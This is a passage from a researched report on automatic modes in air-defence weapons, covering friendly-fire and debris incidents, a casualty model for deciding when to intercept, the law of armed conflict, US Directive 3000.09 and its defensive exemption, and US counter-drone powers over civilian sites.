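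If there was a drone, the defenders correctly identified and hit it, but 32 people were still injured. Lewis and colleagues say that trying to intercept a drone over a residential area would have been "irresponsible". They think the explosion is broadly consistent with a PAC-2, an older type of Patriot interceptor. A PAC-2 carries a warhead of roughly 90 kilograms, while a typical Shahed-136 drone carries perhaps 30 to 50. Intercepting a Shahed with a PAC-2 at low altitude can therefore cause a larger explosion above the houses than the drone could have caused alone.

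The battery's firing mode is not publicly known. A person may have authorised the shot, since the Army manual requires Patriot crews to engage aircraft and cruise missiles manually, but wartime orders can differ, and a false track could have looked like a ballistic missile. The same explosion could have happened in either mode. Human approval of a shot at a correctly identified drone protects the people below only if the display, the settings or the operator's own knowledge accounts for where the interceptor will explode. The crew also had little time to intervene after launch, because the flash came about eight seconds into the video, and even an aborted missile falls somewhere.

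Airwars still graded the incident as "contested" in an assessment updated on 10 July 2026, and listed the positions of both the American and Iranian militaries as "not yet assessed".

### Stray rounds: USS Jarrett and USS Missouri

On 25 February 1991, off the coast of Kuwait, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, thin strips that reflect radar, to decoy missiles. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, fired at the chaff and hit the Missouri. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents*, the Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds had struck the ship. Most had lost so much energy that they bounced off, but one went through a thin bulkhead and a guest berth. Nobody was hurt.

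The Department of Defense says the incident happened during an Iraqi missile attack, in which a British destroyer shot down the incoming missile. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places it later that day, during a false alarm. In that account, the crew of another British destroyer warned the other ships of a missile after seeing smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up. The Missouri released chaff, which drifted between the two American ships.

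In both accounts, the Jarrett's gun was in automatic mode, which makes this incident a much clearer example of automatic fire hitting a bystander than the Bahrain explosion. The Department of Defense says the gun malfunctioned but doesn't explain how. The gun may instead have worked as designed, because chaff is meant to look like a target to radar, and Phalanx judges targets by their radar returns and movement. Neither account mentions whether anyone tried to stop the gun.

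In this incident, the gun's system misclassified chaff as a missile, and the Missouri was in the line of fire behind it. Rounds fired at chaff pass straight through. Even if a real missile had been there, rounds that missed it could have hit the Missouri.

### The South African accident of 2007

On 12 October 2007, a 35-millimetre anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers and injured 15 at the South African army's training centre at Lohatla. The first press accounts suggested that the gun's computer was out of control. The Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007) describes a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun that emptied its magazine while an officer tried to stop it.

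The defence minister, Lekota (2007), gave parliament a different account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. In this account, eight guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, to fire at ground targets. The gun at the right-hand end jammed, and technicians repaired it. When it resumed firing, it swung left, along the line of guns, and fired 15 to 20 rounds in under a second. (Each barrel of this type of gun usually fires about nine rounds a second, so one barrel would take closer to two seconds to fire that many.) Lekota said the guns were in manual mode, in which the crew aims at a target and clamps the barrels in place.

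A board of inquiry found a mechanical cause, Semono (2008) reports in *Lekota*. The connection between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive had broken. The board found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. A pin had also failed in a similar gun in another country, but the manufacturer had not told South Africa.

Engelbrecht's *Software acquitted* (2008) reports that the board and the police both ruled out a software fault. The public evidence therefore does not support the idea that an automatic mode selected the soldiers as targets. But that evidence is incomplete, and an opposition party later demanded that the government publish the full findings (Politicsweb, *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*).

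Richard Young, a defence technology executive quoted by Engelbrecht, disputed the conclusion that nobody had been negligent. He said the information available to him suggested that the crew had not fitted end-stops, which physically prevent a gun from turning outside a set arc. If he is right, these inexpensive metal stops could have contained the failure, whatever caused it.

### Designing for the people nearby

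The ship version of Phalanx fires solid metal rounds, because those that miss usually fall into the sea. On land they could fall on a town, so the land-based version fires explosive rounds that destroy themselves in the air if they hit nothing. Each round has a tracer, a small charge that burns as it flies, and the round explodes when the tracer burns out. The fragments that fall are much smaller than a whole round. Some rounds will still fail to explode. For illustration, if 2 per cent failed, a two-second burst of 150 rounds would drop three unexploded rounds.

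A no-fire sector is a range of directions in which a weapon cannot fire. Engineers can create one with a physical stop, an electrical cut-out or software. At a fixed base, the sector can protect a nearby town or the approach to a runway, but it leaves a gap that an attacker can use. Protecting neighbouring ships is harder because they move. A sector that stops a gun from hitting its own ship's mast would not have protected the Missouri unless somebody had kept updating the Jarrett's settings with the battleship's position. Software limits depend on the gun staying under control, whereas a physical stop can work even after a drive fails.

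Israel's Iron Dome reduces harm by not firing at rockets that are going to miss. Its radar tracks a rocket for the first part of its flight, and a computer calculates the rest of the path from its position and speed, allowing for gravity and air resistance. The computer then compares the predicted landing point with a map of areas to protect. If the rocket is predicted to land in open ground, the system normally leaves it alone, which saves an interceptor and avoids dropping debris elsewhere. Patriot batteries likewise did not fire at six Iraqi missiles in 2003.

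The computer can predict a rocket's landing point more accurately the longer the radar tracks it, but waiting leaves less time to intercept it. Suppose the computer predicts that a rocket will land 300 metres from the nearest house. If the prediction could be wrong by only 50 metres, the people in the house are safe without an interception, but if it could be wrong by 500, the rocket might hit them. The map of where people are can also be wrong, for example if farm workers are in a field marked as empty. This way of deciding what to intercept works best for unguided rockets, which cannot change course after their motors burn out, whereas a drone can turn towards a house at any moment.

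Trophy, the Israeli system that protects tanks from rockets and missiles, can endanger soldiers on foot within a few metres of the tank. Its radar detects an incoming rocket and its computer calculates whether the rocket will hit the vehicle. If so, Trophy fires a burst of small metal projectiles to destroy the rocket just before it arrives. Nearby soldiers could be hit by the projectiles, by fragments of the rocket or by the blast if its warhead explodes.

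Trophy's designers kept its burst narrow and made the system ignore rockets that would miss. Armies also set a danger zone around the vehicle, which soldiers on foot should stay out of while the system is on. However, infantry often walk close to tanks to protect them from ambush and to use them as cover. The commander can switch Trophy off when soldiers are too close, but a rocket that then hits the tank may injure those soldiers as well as the crew. The risk from Trophy is therefore the difference between the harm it does and the harm an unprotected hit would do, and this difference may be small or even negative.

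### When is it better not to fire?

The formula for the engagement threshold dealt mainly with doubt about a track's identity. Suppose instead that a drone is certainly hostile and the defenders want as few people as possible killed or injured. Let *A* be the expected number of casualties if they leave it alone, *h* the chance that an interceptor stops it, and *s* the expected number of casualties from the shot itself, including debris. If they fire, the expected number of casualties is:

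(1 − *h*) × *A* + *s*

Firing is better than leaving the drone alone when *h* × *A* is greater than *s*.

The numbers below are illustrative. A drone that hits an occupied building causes eight casualties, the average for two strikes that together killed four people and injured 12, according to Amnesty International's *Deadly drone strikes on Bahrain and Saudi Arabia may constitute war crimes* (2026). The average for all drones that get through is probably lower, since many hit nobody. A shot over housing has a 90 per cent chance of stopping the drone and causes one casualty on average. An earlier shot over water harms nobody by itself, but has only an 80 per cent chance of stopping the drone because the drone is further away.

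| Chance that the drone would hit an occupied building | Leave it alone | Fire over housing | Fire earlier, over water |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 casualties | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 14% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 5% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Firing over water is best in every row, even though the interceptor is more likely to miss. A miss may leave time for another attempt over housing, which would reduce the expected casualties in the top row from 0.8 to about 0.3. But firing over water requires a radar that detects the drone early enough and water with no boats on it. Wreckage can travel 700 metres, so the interception also has to happen well before the drone reaches the coast.

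If the drone is already over the city, the defenders should fire only if the chance that it will hit an occupied building is above about 14 per cent. The other numbers would have to change a great deal to reverse the choice in the top row. The chance of stopping the drone would have to fall from 90 per cent to below 25 per cent, or average casualties from the shot would have to rise from one to more than 3.6. For casualties to rise that much, about one shot in nine would have to hurt as many people as the Bahrain explosion.

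The chance that a weapon would hit a home if not intercepted is the deciding number, and it is also the hardest to estimate for a drone. A drone flying over Mahazza towards the refinery might have had only a small chance, while one aimed at the neighbourhood would have had a high one, and the two could have looked the same on radar until the last few seconds. Counting only casualties also leaves out the target's value. Within hours of the attack, the refinery's owner declared force majeure, meaning that it could not meet its contracts. Defenders might reasonably accept some risk from debris to prevent that, or to keep a hospital's power on, but they would then have to decide how much risk to impose on the people living below.

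In automatic mode, somebody has to make this choice before the drone appears. A commander could allow automatic fire over the sea and require a person's approval over the city, where the operator might know that a drone is heading for an empty car park. This would also be one way to take the precautions that the law of war requires. It would work less well during a large raid, because the drones that got past the first line would reach the city together and the operator would have to judge each one. Dropping debris on a city is harder to justify in peacetime, because far fewer of the drones overhead are weapons.

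## What do law and policy require of an automatic mode?

No treaty bans automatic fire by air defences. The law of armed conflict governs it like any other use of force, and its duties fall on the people who switch the mode on, because software can't obey or break a law. Some governments add policies. The US policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, makes a special allowance for defences against sudden or massed attacks.

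### The commander's duties at activation

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy "whether in offence or in defence". Shooting down a drone is therefore an attack in the legal sense. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts that its basic principles bind every state.

These principles require commanders to distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that all of them are harder to apply because the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

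The rule of *distinction* allows a commander to attack only military targets. In semi-automatic mode, an officer can judge whether the track on the screen is a military target. Before activating an automatic mode, a commander has to judge whether everything likely to meet the engagement threshold in that airspace and period will be one. With the same software and settings, automatic fire at unknown tracks may be lawful over an empty stretch of sea but unlawful beside a working airport.

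The law sets no percentage for how sure the commander must be. The protocol requires attackers to treat people as civilians in case of doubt, but lawyers disagree about how much doubt triggers this duty and whether danger to the defenders can justify a quicker decision. The rule that sets engagement thresholds by weighing the harm from each kind of error is not a legal test. If a weapon that got through would be deadly enough, following the rule can mean firing at a track that is 99 per cent likely to be harmless. That would be very hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction if the harmless aircraft were civilian.

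*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The commander has to estimate both when activating the automatic mode, before the computer has chosen its shots. The expected harm from debris is close to nothing over open sea, but may be considerable over a neighbourhood like Mahazza in Bahrain, where a Patriot interceptor exploded above people's homes. The law doesn't specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify, so two reasonable commanders could reach different answers.

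*Precautions* include checking that targets are military, choosing weapons and methods that reduce harm, and cancelling an attack that turns out to be wrong. Only feasible precautions are required, and a Phalanx supervisor with two seconds cannot feasibly cancel an attack. The commander therefore has to do more before activation, such as checking flight schedules, asking controllers to hold departures, blocking fire over a town or activating the mode for a shorter period. A Patriot supervisor may have half a minute, and so also has a duty to take precautions after activation. A commander who assigns an untrained supervisor has arguably failed to take a feasible precaution.

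The law is unsettled on whether one activation counts as one attack or each engagement is a separate attack. If the activation is the attack, a single assessment can cover everything the computer fires at, but that assessment becomes less reliable the longer the mode stays on. If each engagement is an attack, the law seems to require someone to assess each one, which automatic mode is meant to avoid. A short activation after a specific warning causes much less difficulty under either reading.

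### Weapons reviews

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For an automatic mode, reviewers need to know what the software selects as a target, what it mistakes for one and how far the weapon can fire. Article 36 does not bind the United States, but Department of Defense policy requires a legal review whenever a service acquires or modifies an autonomous weapon.

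A review examines the weapon and its intended use, but not the settings a crew uses in operation. A battery could pass review as a defence against ballistic missiles and later fire at an airliner because someone had changed a zone to weapons free.

The Pentagon now wants faster legal reviews of counter-drone weapons. Lawyers should generally finish within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a press release carried by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. This seems realistic for a jammer much like one they have already approved, but it is short for a gun with a trained classifier, because lawyers can judge the classifier's mistakes only from test data.

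### Who answers for a wrongful engagement

A state is responsible for what its forces do, whether a person or a computer selected the target. Governments often pay compensation without admitting fault. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Iran Air 655, but did not accept legal liability. Some relatives had also sued the US government and companies that built Aegis, but a federal appeals court dismissed their case in 1992, largely because American law bars claims arising from combat.

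Individuals are harder to hold responsible. The war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so an honest mistake doesn't qualify. A commander who knew that airliners would meet the conditions for automatic fire would be in a far worse legal position than one who unknowingly relied on a faulty IFF set. Superiors can also be held responsible for crimes they should have prevented, but this doctrine applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a computer is not a subordinate in that sense.

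Just Security describes a related gap in responsibility. Suppose a brigade sends a drone swarm after a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then hunt the tanks one by one and their attacks are unlawful, it is unclear how the commander who approved the original target would be held responsible. The same problem could arise in air defence if a commander authorised fire at one flight of bombers and it split up among other traffic.

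The law of armed conflict mostly does not cover fratricide, because its rule of distinction protects civilians rather than a force's own pilots. Fratricide is instead a matter for military discipline, and CENTCOM found no grounds for disciplinary action in either of the 2003 cases in which Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive, first issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, sets design and testing standards and requires some weapons to go through a senior review, but it does not ban weapons that fire by themselves.

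Its central standard is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security notes that this phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016, the US mission to the United Nations described it as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The standard does not require a person to approve each shot, so the judgement a person makes when activating the mode can satisfy it. Some philosophers of human control also defend this position.

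The directive's limits on the time and area of an engagement are also flexible, because they depend on what the commander intended. They prevent a missile from diverting to a new target, but they don't limit how long the mode may stay on. A commander who intends to leave it on for a month can do so.

The testing rules require testers to use realistic conditions, including an enemy who adapts, and to look for unexpected behaviour. After software changes, testers must check that safety features still work. Operators need clear feedback on the system's status, which might have helped the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown.

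How closely projects follow such rules is less certain. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. The survey concerned a separate set of AI guidelines, and some projects were at an early stage, but the directive also depends on monitoring systems after they are fielded.

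The senior review requires three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design and the plan for its use account for "risks to non-targets". The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need.

### The defensive exemption on a ship, at a base and in a city

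Many air defences don't need this review. The directive exempts "operator-supervised" weapons that engage "materiel targets for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". The weapons must be defending either "installations with personnel" or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people on board. A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

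| Condition | Warship at sea | Air base | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone supervises and can end the engagement | Yes, though Phalanx leaves only seconds | Yes | Yes, if a crew is on watch |
| The target is "materiel" | Yes for missiles and drones | Yes for missiles and drones | Yes for missiles and drones |
| The defence is "local" | Yes for close threats | Yes near the base, less clearly at long range | Doubtful |
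| It protects something the exemption covers | Yes, a crewed ship | Yes, an installation with personnel | Perhaps a staffed site, but not clearly the whole city |
| The attack is time-critical or a saturation attack | Yes for a fast missile | Yes for a missile or large raid | Yes for a large raid, but doubtful for one slow drone |

The ship is the easiest case, but even there the word "materiel" is ambiguous. The directive uses the definition in the Pentagon's dictionary, which covers military equipment in general. A fighter is military equipment with a person inside, and the directive does not specify whether crewed aircraft count as materiel.

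The exemption also covers defending a base, even with a weapon outside its fence, because it includes "networked defense" from elsewhere. Suppose a Patriot battery at the base adds a nearby town to its list of defended places. If this new use falls outside the exemption, the commander must get specific approval. But the directive calls for officials to document their reliance on the exemption before development and before fielding, not each time a crew changes its list, so the change could easily escape notice.

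A weapon bought to defend a whole city would probably need the senior review, though a power station inside the city might qualify as an installation with personnel. Needing the review would not make the weapon illegal. The powers to use such a weapon over American soil come from other laws.

The exemption removes only the senior review. Exempt weapons still need testing, trained operators, a legal review and a design that allows human judgement.

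### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors kept deploying autonomous weapons. It also argues that AI can protect American troops and make operations precise enough to reduce civilian harm. But it requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

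Drones have strengthened the case for acting quickly. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November memorandum in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction". This risk is worth recording because people at a base without a working defence can be killed while officials compare test reports. But a process that records only this risk will undercount the harm from wrongful engagements.

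A week after Trump's order, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine Corps veteran, warned in a letter to Hegseth that weaker safeguards or rushed reviews could lead to friendly fire and harm civilians in countries that host American forces (Gallego, 2026). Those countries might then restrict US access to bases or airspace, which would give an enemy a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an incident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had assessed that danger and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in their territory.

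The argument has particular force for air defence, where an enemy already chooses what appears on the radar. But under the existing exemption, a new gun or missile to protect a base can already skip the senior review, so removing that review would save no time. Fielding these weapons faster would mainly mean shortening testing and legal review. When the errors that matter are rare, testing is a poor place to save time because shorter tests are less likely to reveal them.

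No revised directive appears to be public as of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text is still the latest that outsiders can check. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memorandum on the Pentagon's planned drone command. The reported milestones do not include a revised directive, but this is weak evidence because the memorandum has a different purpose.

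Nothing public establishes that a classified revision exists either, but two other documents could be mistaken for one. Trump's order called for a classified annex within 90 days, separate from the update to the directive. The targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April is unpublished but, according to NDTV, not classified. A secret change is possible, and rumours of one are hard to disprove because the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*.

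### What Congress has done

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, archived in AGORA, requires the secretary of defense to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or its successor. The notice must explain the reason, describe the weapon and give the expected duration. An exempt air defence system needs no waiver of the senior review, so Congress would not learn about it through these notices.

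The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a bill by two senior Democratic senators, would put much of the directive into law. It would require the Pentagon to sort autonomous weapons by risk to human life, verify them before development and fielding, and renew each verification after three years. It would also require a person to monitor any deployed AI-enabled weapon consistently.

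For air defence, however, the bill's exemption is wider than the directive's. It covers operator-supervised weapons that engage "materiel targets to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks", and omits the word "local" and the list of what the weapon may defend, so city defence would qualify. The bill would also exempt these weapons from its own requirements on human judgement, monitoring, legal review and testing, whereas the directive exempts them only from the senior review. A separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgement would still apply. The existing directive's requirements might also continue to apply, but the Pentagon can rewrite them without asking Congress.

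In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill into its draft defence act for 2027, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft adds a requirement to record how a weapon selects its targets, and a repository of failures and near-misses. The repository could supply some of the missing data on correct and mistaken decisions. But testing would depend on an office whose budget the Pentagon wants to cut by two-thirds. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, though it would extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Liang called it uncertain whether the Senate text will become law.

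### Other governments and the Red Cross

British policy since 2022 has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the system in real time or setting its limits beforehand, so an Aegis-style doctrine statement could satisfy the policy. In 2022, China proposed a much narrower rule to the United Nations. Its list of features that make an autonomous weapon unacceptable includes that the weapon cannot be stopped once it has started. A Phalanx with a working hold-fire control lacks that feature, even if the operator has very little time to use the control.

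The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter and more specific rules. Since 2021 it has called for bans on autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict and on those designed to target people. It would allow others within limits:

- The targets should be of a restricted type, such as objects that are military by nature.
- The weapon should operate only for a limited time, in a limited area and on a limited scale.
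- The situation should be suitable, for example one without civilians present.
- A person should supervise effectively and be able to intervene in time.

A warship that switches on Phalanx for ten minutes in an empty sea meets most of these, although probably no one could intervene in time. A Patriot battery in automatic mode for 30 days near an air route does much worse. The limit on duration is especially useful because it is easy to check, exposes fewer friendly and civilian aircraft to automatic fire, and has no equivalent in the directive.

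### The Geneva negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In September 2026, its expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not decide whether the instrument should be binding. The group's newer wording, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", is closer to American and British policy than to campaigners' demands, and it makes it easier to count settings made before activation as human control.

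Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the Stop Killer Robots coalition, urged governments to negotiate a binding protocol within a year. At the review conference that ended on 21 November, states instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN vote in October.

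Existing air defences could fall under a future instrument. The expert group's definition depends on what a weapon does rather than its age or whether it uses AI, so Patriot's fixed rules would not exclude it. The definition also requires that an engagement could result in loss of life, which is harder to apply. A Patriot that can fire automatically at crewed aircraft seems to qualify, but a gun limited to intercepting mortar shells is more doubtful. For now, the agreed elements create no new legal duties for either system.

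### Is the defensive exemption a sound boundary?

The exemption has a good rationale. It applies when people are under attack, the target is an object, a supervisor is present and delay can be fatal. These conditions resemble several of the Red Cross's limits. They cover a ship defending itself but not a drone that searches a province for tanks. A senior review of every new close-in gun might add months of delay but little safety, particularly if the gun works much like its predecessors.

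Critics of this kind of boundary, such as Bode and Watts, worry about the precedent air defence sets. The April targeting doctrine gives their concern some support. According to NDTV, it says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". This argument from speed used to apply mainly to incoming missiles, and the doctrine extends it to targeting in general. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the whole directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

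The exemption for defence has existed since 2012 without turning into a general permission to attack, so precedent alone doesn't show that the boundary will fail. The wording is a more immediate concern, because "time-critical" could describe a mobile launcher about to fire as well as a missile already in the air. The directive's requirement of "local defense" makes it difficult to pass off a distant strike on that launcher as an interception. The Coons-Reed bill would remove that requirement, and the distinction would then depend entirely on how "intercept" is interpreted.

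Even without future misuse, the exemption also has a weakness, because it is based on what the weapon protects and not on who else is within range. Phalanx and Patriot can both qualify, although Patriot's much longer range puts many more uninvolved aircraft at risk. Exempt weapons do not need the senior officials' check on risks to non-targets, even though most of the known victims of air defence errors were non-targets. A better rule would keep the word "local" and require the senior review wherever civilian aircraft regularly fly within range. This would cover the batteries most likely to shoot down an airliner while still exempting ships in empty seas.

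## Can military practice guide automatic defence of civilian airspace and infrastructure?

Military practice is a good guide to detecting and tracking drones automatically over civilian sites, but not to shooting them down automatically in peacetime, mainly because almost every drone near an airport or a power station belongs to someone who means no harm.

### Drones over airports, power stations and bases

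Reports of drones closed Copenhagen airport for about four hours in September 2025 and disrupted Munich airport on two nights the following month. That November, the operator of Belgium's Doel nuclear power station reported several drones over the plant. In the United States, the head of Northern Command has said that drones intrude on military bases once or twice a day, but that he could not tell whether intrusions were increasing or more sensors were detecting them. Cory Siskind, whose company sells drone-analysis software, relayed both statements in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026).

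Other counts are much higher. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports that officials told Congress they had detected more than 27,000 drones within 500 metres of the Mexican border in the last six months of 2024, or nearly 150 a day. The FBI seized more than 700 drones during the 2026 football World Cup, according to MeriTalk's *Five Federal Agencies Agree to Coordinate Counter-Drone Technology, Aviation Safety*. These figures don't separate attackers from smugglers, hobbyists and people who didn't know the rules. But some threats are serious. The US attorney general said the FBI had arrested five men that summer on accusations of planning to use explosive drones around a White House event, according to UA.News' *US accelerates deployment of counter-drone systems*.

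The US Air Force's Air Mobility Command wants its analysts to classify drone pilots as "careless, clueless, or criminal". A radar can measure a drone's speed and height, but it can't show which kind of pilot is flying it.

Defenders can respond in several ways, and the more forceful ones endanger more people.

| Response | How it works | Main danger to others |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Radar, radio receivers, cameras or microphones find and follow the drone | Wasted effort on false alarms |
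| Finding the pilot | Police trace the drone's signal and stop the person flying it | Very little |
| Jamming | A transmitter drowns out the drone's control or navigation signals | Interference with aircraft radios, radars and GPS |
| Takeover | A transmitter imitates the pilot's commands and lands the drone | Little, if it works on that model |
| Net or ramming drone | A small interceptor catches or hits the drone | Falling drones |
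| Laser or microwave beam | Heat or a radio pulse disables the drone | A beam that continues past the target, and a falling drone |
| Gun | Bullets or fragments destroy the drone | Stray rounds and debris |

### Automatic detection without automatic force

If a computer mistakes a gull for a drone, a false alarm wastes a few seconds of an operator's time, but automatic fire sends bullets or a laser beam across the sky. A site can therefore set a low threshold for sounding an alarm, so that it misses few drones, and a much higher one for using force.

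Detection could be automated much further. Siskind told Vincent that some American troops on recent deployments logged drone sightings in a spreadsheet and turned them into a slide for their commander every day. Air Mobility Command used to send its data away for analysis that took two months, so the report was out of date when it came back. The Air Force has now agreed to spend up to $2 million more on software from Siskind's company, which compares flights across bases and recommends which ones need a closer look. People who rely on these recommendations can still be prone to automation bias, but they usually have time to check them because the software does not control a weapon.

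American rules for local police also separate detecting drones from stopping them. A system that can do both counts as a "mitigation system", with stricter requirements, only while its ability to stop drones is switched on.

### Who may stop a drone in the United States

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one is normally a federal crime, and jamming or taking over its signals can break other laws. Stopping a drone therefore requires a legal exemption, which Congress has given to four federal departments: Defense, Justice, Homeland Security and Energy.

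The military's exemption is section 130i of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It allows the defense secretary to authorise troops, civilian staff and trained contractors to track a drone, warn its operator, jam it, take it over or destroy it with reasonable force. The drone must threaten a "covered" facility in the United States, which must have gone through a risk assessment and relate directly to one of 11 military missions, such as nuclear deterrence or missile defence. Since December 2025, these missions have included the security of other closed bases that the secretary certifies as critical. An ordinary civilian airport or power station would not qualify.

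Section 130i neither permits nor forbids an automatic mode. It requires the Pentagon to publish reports on its counter-drone activity, including whether it damaged or destroyed drones "properly or improperly". The power expires at the end of 2030.

Bases have not always been able to use the powers the law gives them. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) found more than 20 policy documents, some of them contradictory. Under a 2020 policy, a base had to buy and test equipment before applying for permission to use it, and a large percentage of bases had no permission. Bases without permission could still defend themselves against a hostile act.

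The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had already replaced about ten older memoranda with new guidance in December 2025. *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, the department's fact sheet on that guidance, explains that commanders may act beyond the base's fence and may treat unauthorised surveillance as a threat. The department deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria". A commander who wanted an automatic mode would therefore have to add exact criteria, because a computer cannot interpret flexible ones as an officer can.

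The Department of Energy may protect certain nuclear sites, including weapons laboratories and factories, from drones under the U.S. Code's *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* (2025). The Justice and Homeland Security departments have had counter-drone powers since 2018. The SAFER SKIES Act of December 2025 widened those powers and gave state and local police counter-drone powers for the first time, including to protect critical infrastructure.

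The police rules took effect in July 2026. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* and the sections that follow it, a certified officer must decide in real time that the particular drone poses a credible threat. A certified officer must also personally give the command to stop it, not just supervise someone else who does. This effectively rules out an automatic mode, because an officer who switched one on would be authorising force against drones that nobody had assessed yet. The rules also forbid any action that would endanger the public more than the drone does, counting falling debris as a danger.

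Police normally have to give 30 days' notice of an operation and submit a plan a week ahead, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026). Once they activate a system that can stop drones, they have five minutes to tell air traffic control. Critical infrastructure can have a standing plan for up to a year, but few people can carry one out. By 1 July, the FBI's training centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) reports. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, and these agencies have an average of 1.3 trained officers each. The shortage is a reason to automate more, though training more officers would also help.

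Police contractors cannot use the new powers, and the act gives none to the companies that own power stations. The wireless industry's trade body, CTIA, is challenging federal decisions on counter-drone equipment, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA argues that one of the decisions conflicts with the communications regulator's interpretation of jamming.

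### The Pentagon's memorandum on delay

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's instruction to record delays as a "risk of inaction" appears in both versions of a memorandum. Hegseth signed the first on 28 September 2026 and issued a corrected copy dated 5 November. Vincent found that the corrected copy removes references to a particular deputy general counsel and sends completed legal reviews through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone office.

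According to ExecutiveGov, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, and if nobody answers within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. Officials should grant interim approvals where tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. They must accept another service's test results for the same threat, and may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates a new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* that the task force will keep a shared store of hazard assessments and technical data.

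The Pentagon says the memorandum does not change the existing rules on operational use. It therefore gives commanders no new authority to fire, automatically or otherwise, but it does affect which equipment a base has and how thoroughly that equipment has been tested there.

Sharing test results between bases makes sense for questions such as whether a jammer disturbs aircraft radios, since bases with similar equipment should get similar results. It is riskier for software that identifies drones, because the share of false alarms changes with local air traffic. Reviewers could reduce this risk by treating a large difference in traffic as a material change.

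### The El Paso closure

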